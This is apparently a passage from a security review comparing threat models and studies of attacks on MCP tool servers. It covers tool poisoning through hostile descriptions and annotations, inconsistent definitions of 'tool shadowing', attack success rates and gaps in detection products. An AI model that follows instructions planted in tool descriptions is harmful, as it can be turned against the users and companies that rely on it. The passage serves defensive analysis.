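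Attacks through annotations had a similar success rate of 24.3%, but judging by the number of runs, this figure comes from a single scenario, and another wording might have produced a very different result. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test prompt templates, which are reusable instructions that a server can also supply, because the agent frameworks in the study gave them no way to do so.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed five security products. According to their table, two of the products detect hostile descriptions and none detects hostile text elsewhere in the schema. They write that the five products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but the table lists only ten different threats as covered.

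**Effects between servers.** The threat models also define "tool shadowing" inconsistently. Invariant Labs used the term for a description that changes how the model uses another server's tool. Huang and colleagues define it as a malicious tool posing as a legitimate one, and Shen and colleagues base their two shadowing entries on similar or conflicting names. A team that followed Huang's or Shen's definition could check for duplicate names, find none and conclude that its servers cannot affect one another.

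The tests cover few combinations of servers. Huang and colleagues' procedure connects each application to one hostile server, and Shaikh and Montaruli used one hostile server and one legitimate server. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite MCP-SafetyBench, a benchmark with tasks across several servers, as evidence that safety declines as tasks get longer and involve more interactions between servers. That is a good reason to model the particular set of servers a company uses, which a list of individual threats does not do.

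None of these models estimates how likely an attack is. Huang and colleagues' scores omit how often attackers try, MCP-38 records only whether evidence exists, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues deliberately ignored both frequency and success rates when assigning defences. These choices are defensible for a catalogue, but they are a problem for a company deciding whether to spend its money on checking descriptions, filtering outputs or securing server code.

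Hasan and colleagues come closest to measuring how common tool poisoning is. Of the 1,899 servers they studied, 5.5% (about 100) showed signs of it, according to Huang and colleagues' summary. That figure does not show how many were malicious, since ordinary descriptions often contain instructions too. An estimate would also need to account for how many people use each server and what else their agents can reach. Chu presents a hostile MCP server as one of three "production incidents", but describes what such a server could do without giving a date or a victim.

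Rostamzadeh and colleagues come closest to saying who should be responsible for defence. They compared published defences with their list of attacks and found that most protection focuses on individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host's control of the agent, in network connections and in the supply chain. They regard the host as especially well placed to intervene because it has access to the tool's schema, the model's proposed action and the system's state before anything irreversible happens.

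Their assignments are non-binding recommendations. After the vendors' rejections, the model's own resistance remains the main protection, and Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider guarantees it by contract. If an update made a model easier to mislead, a company relying on that model would have no agreed standard to hold the provider to.
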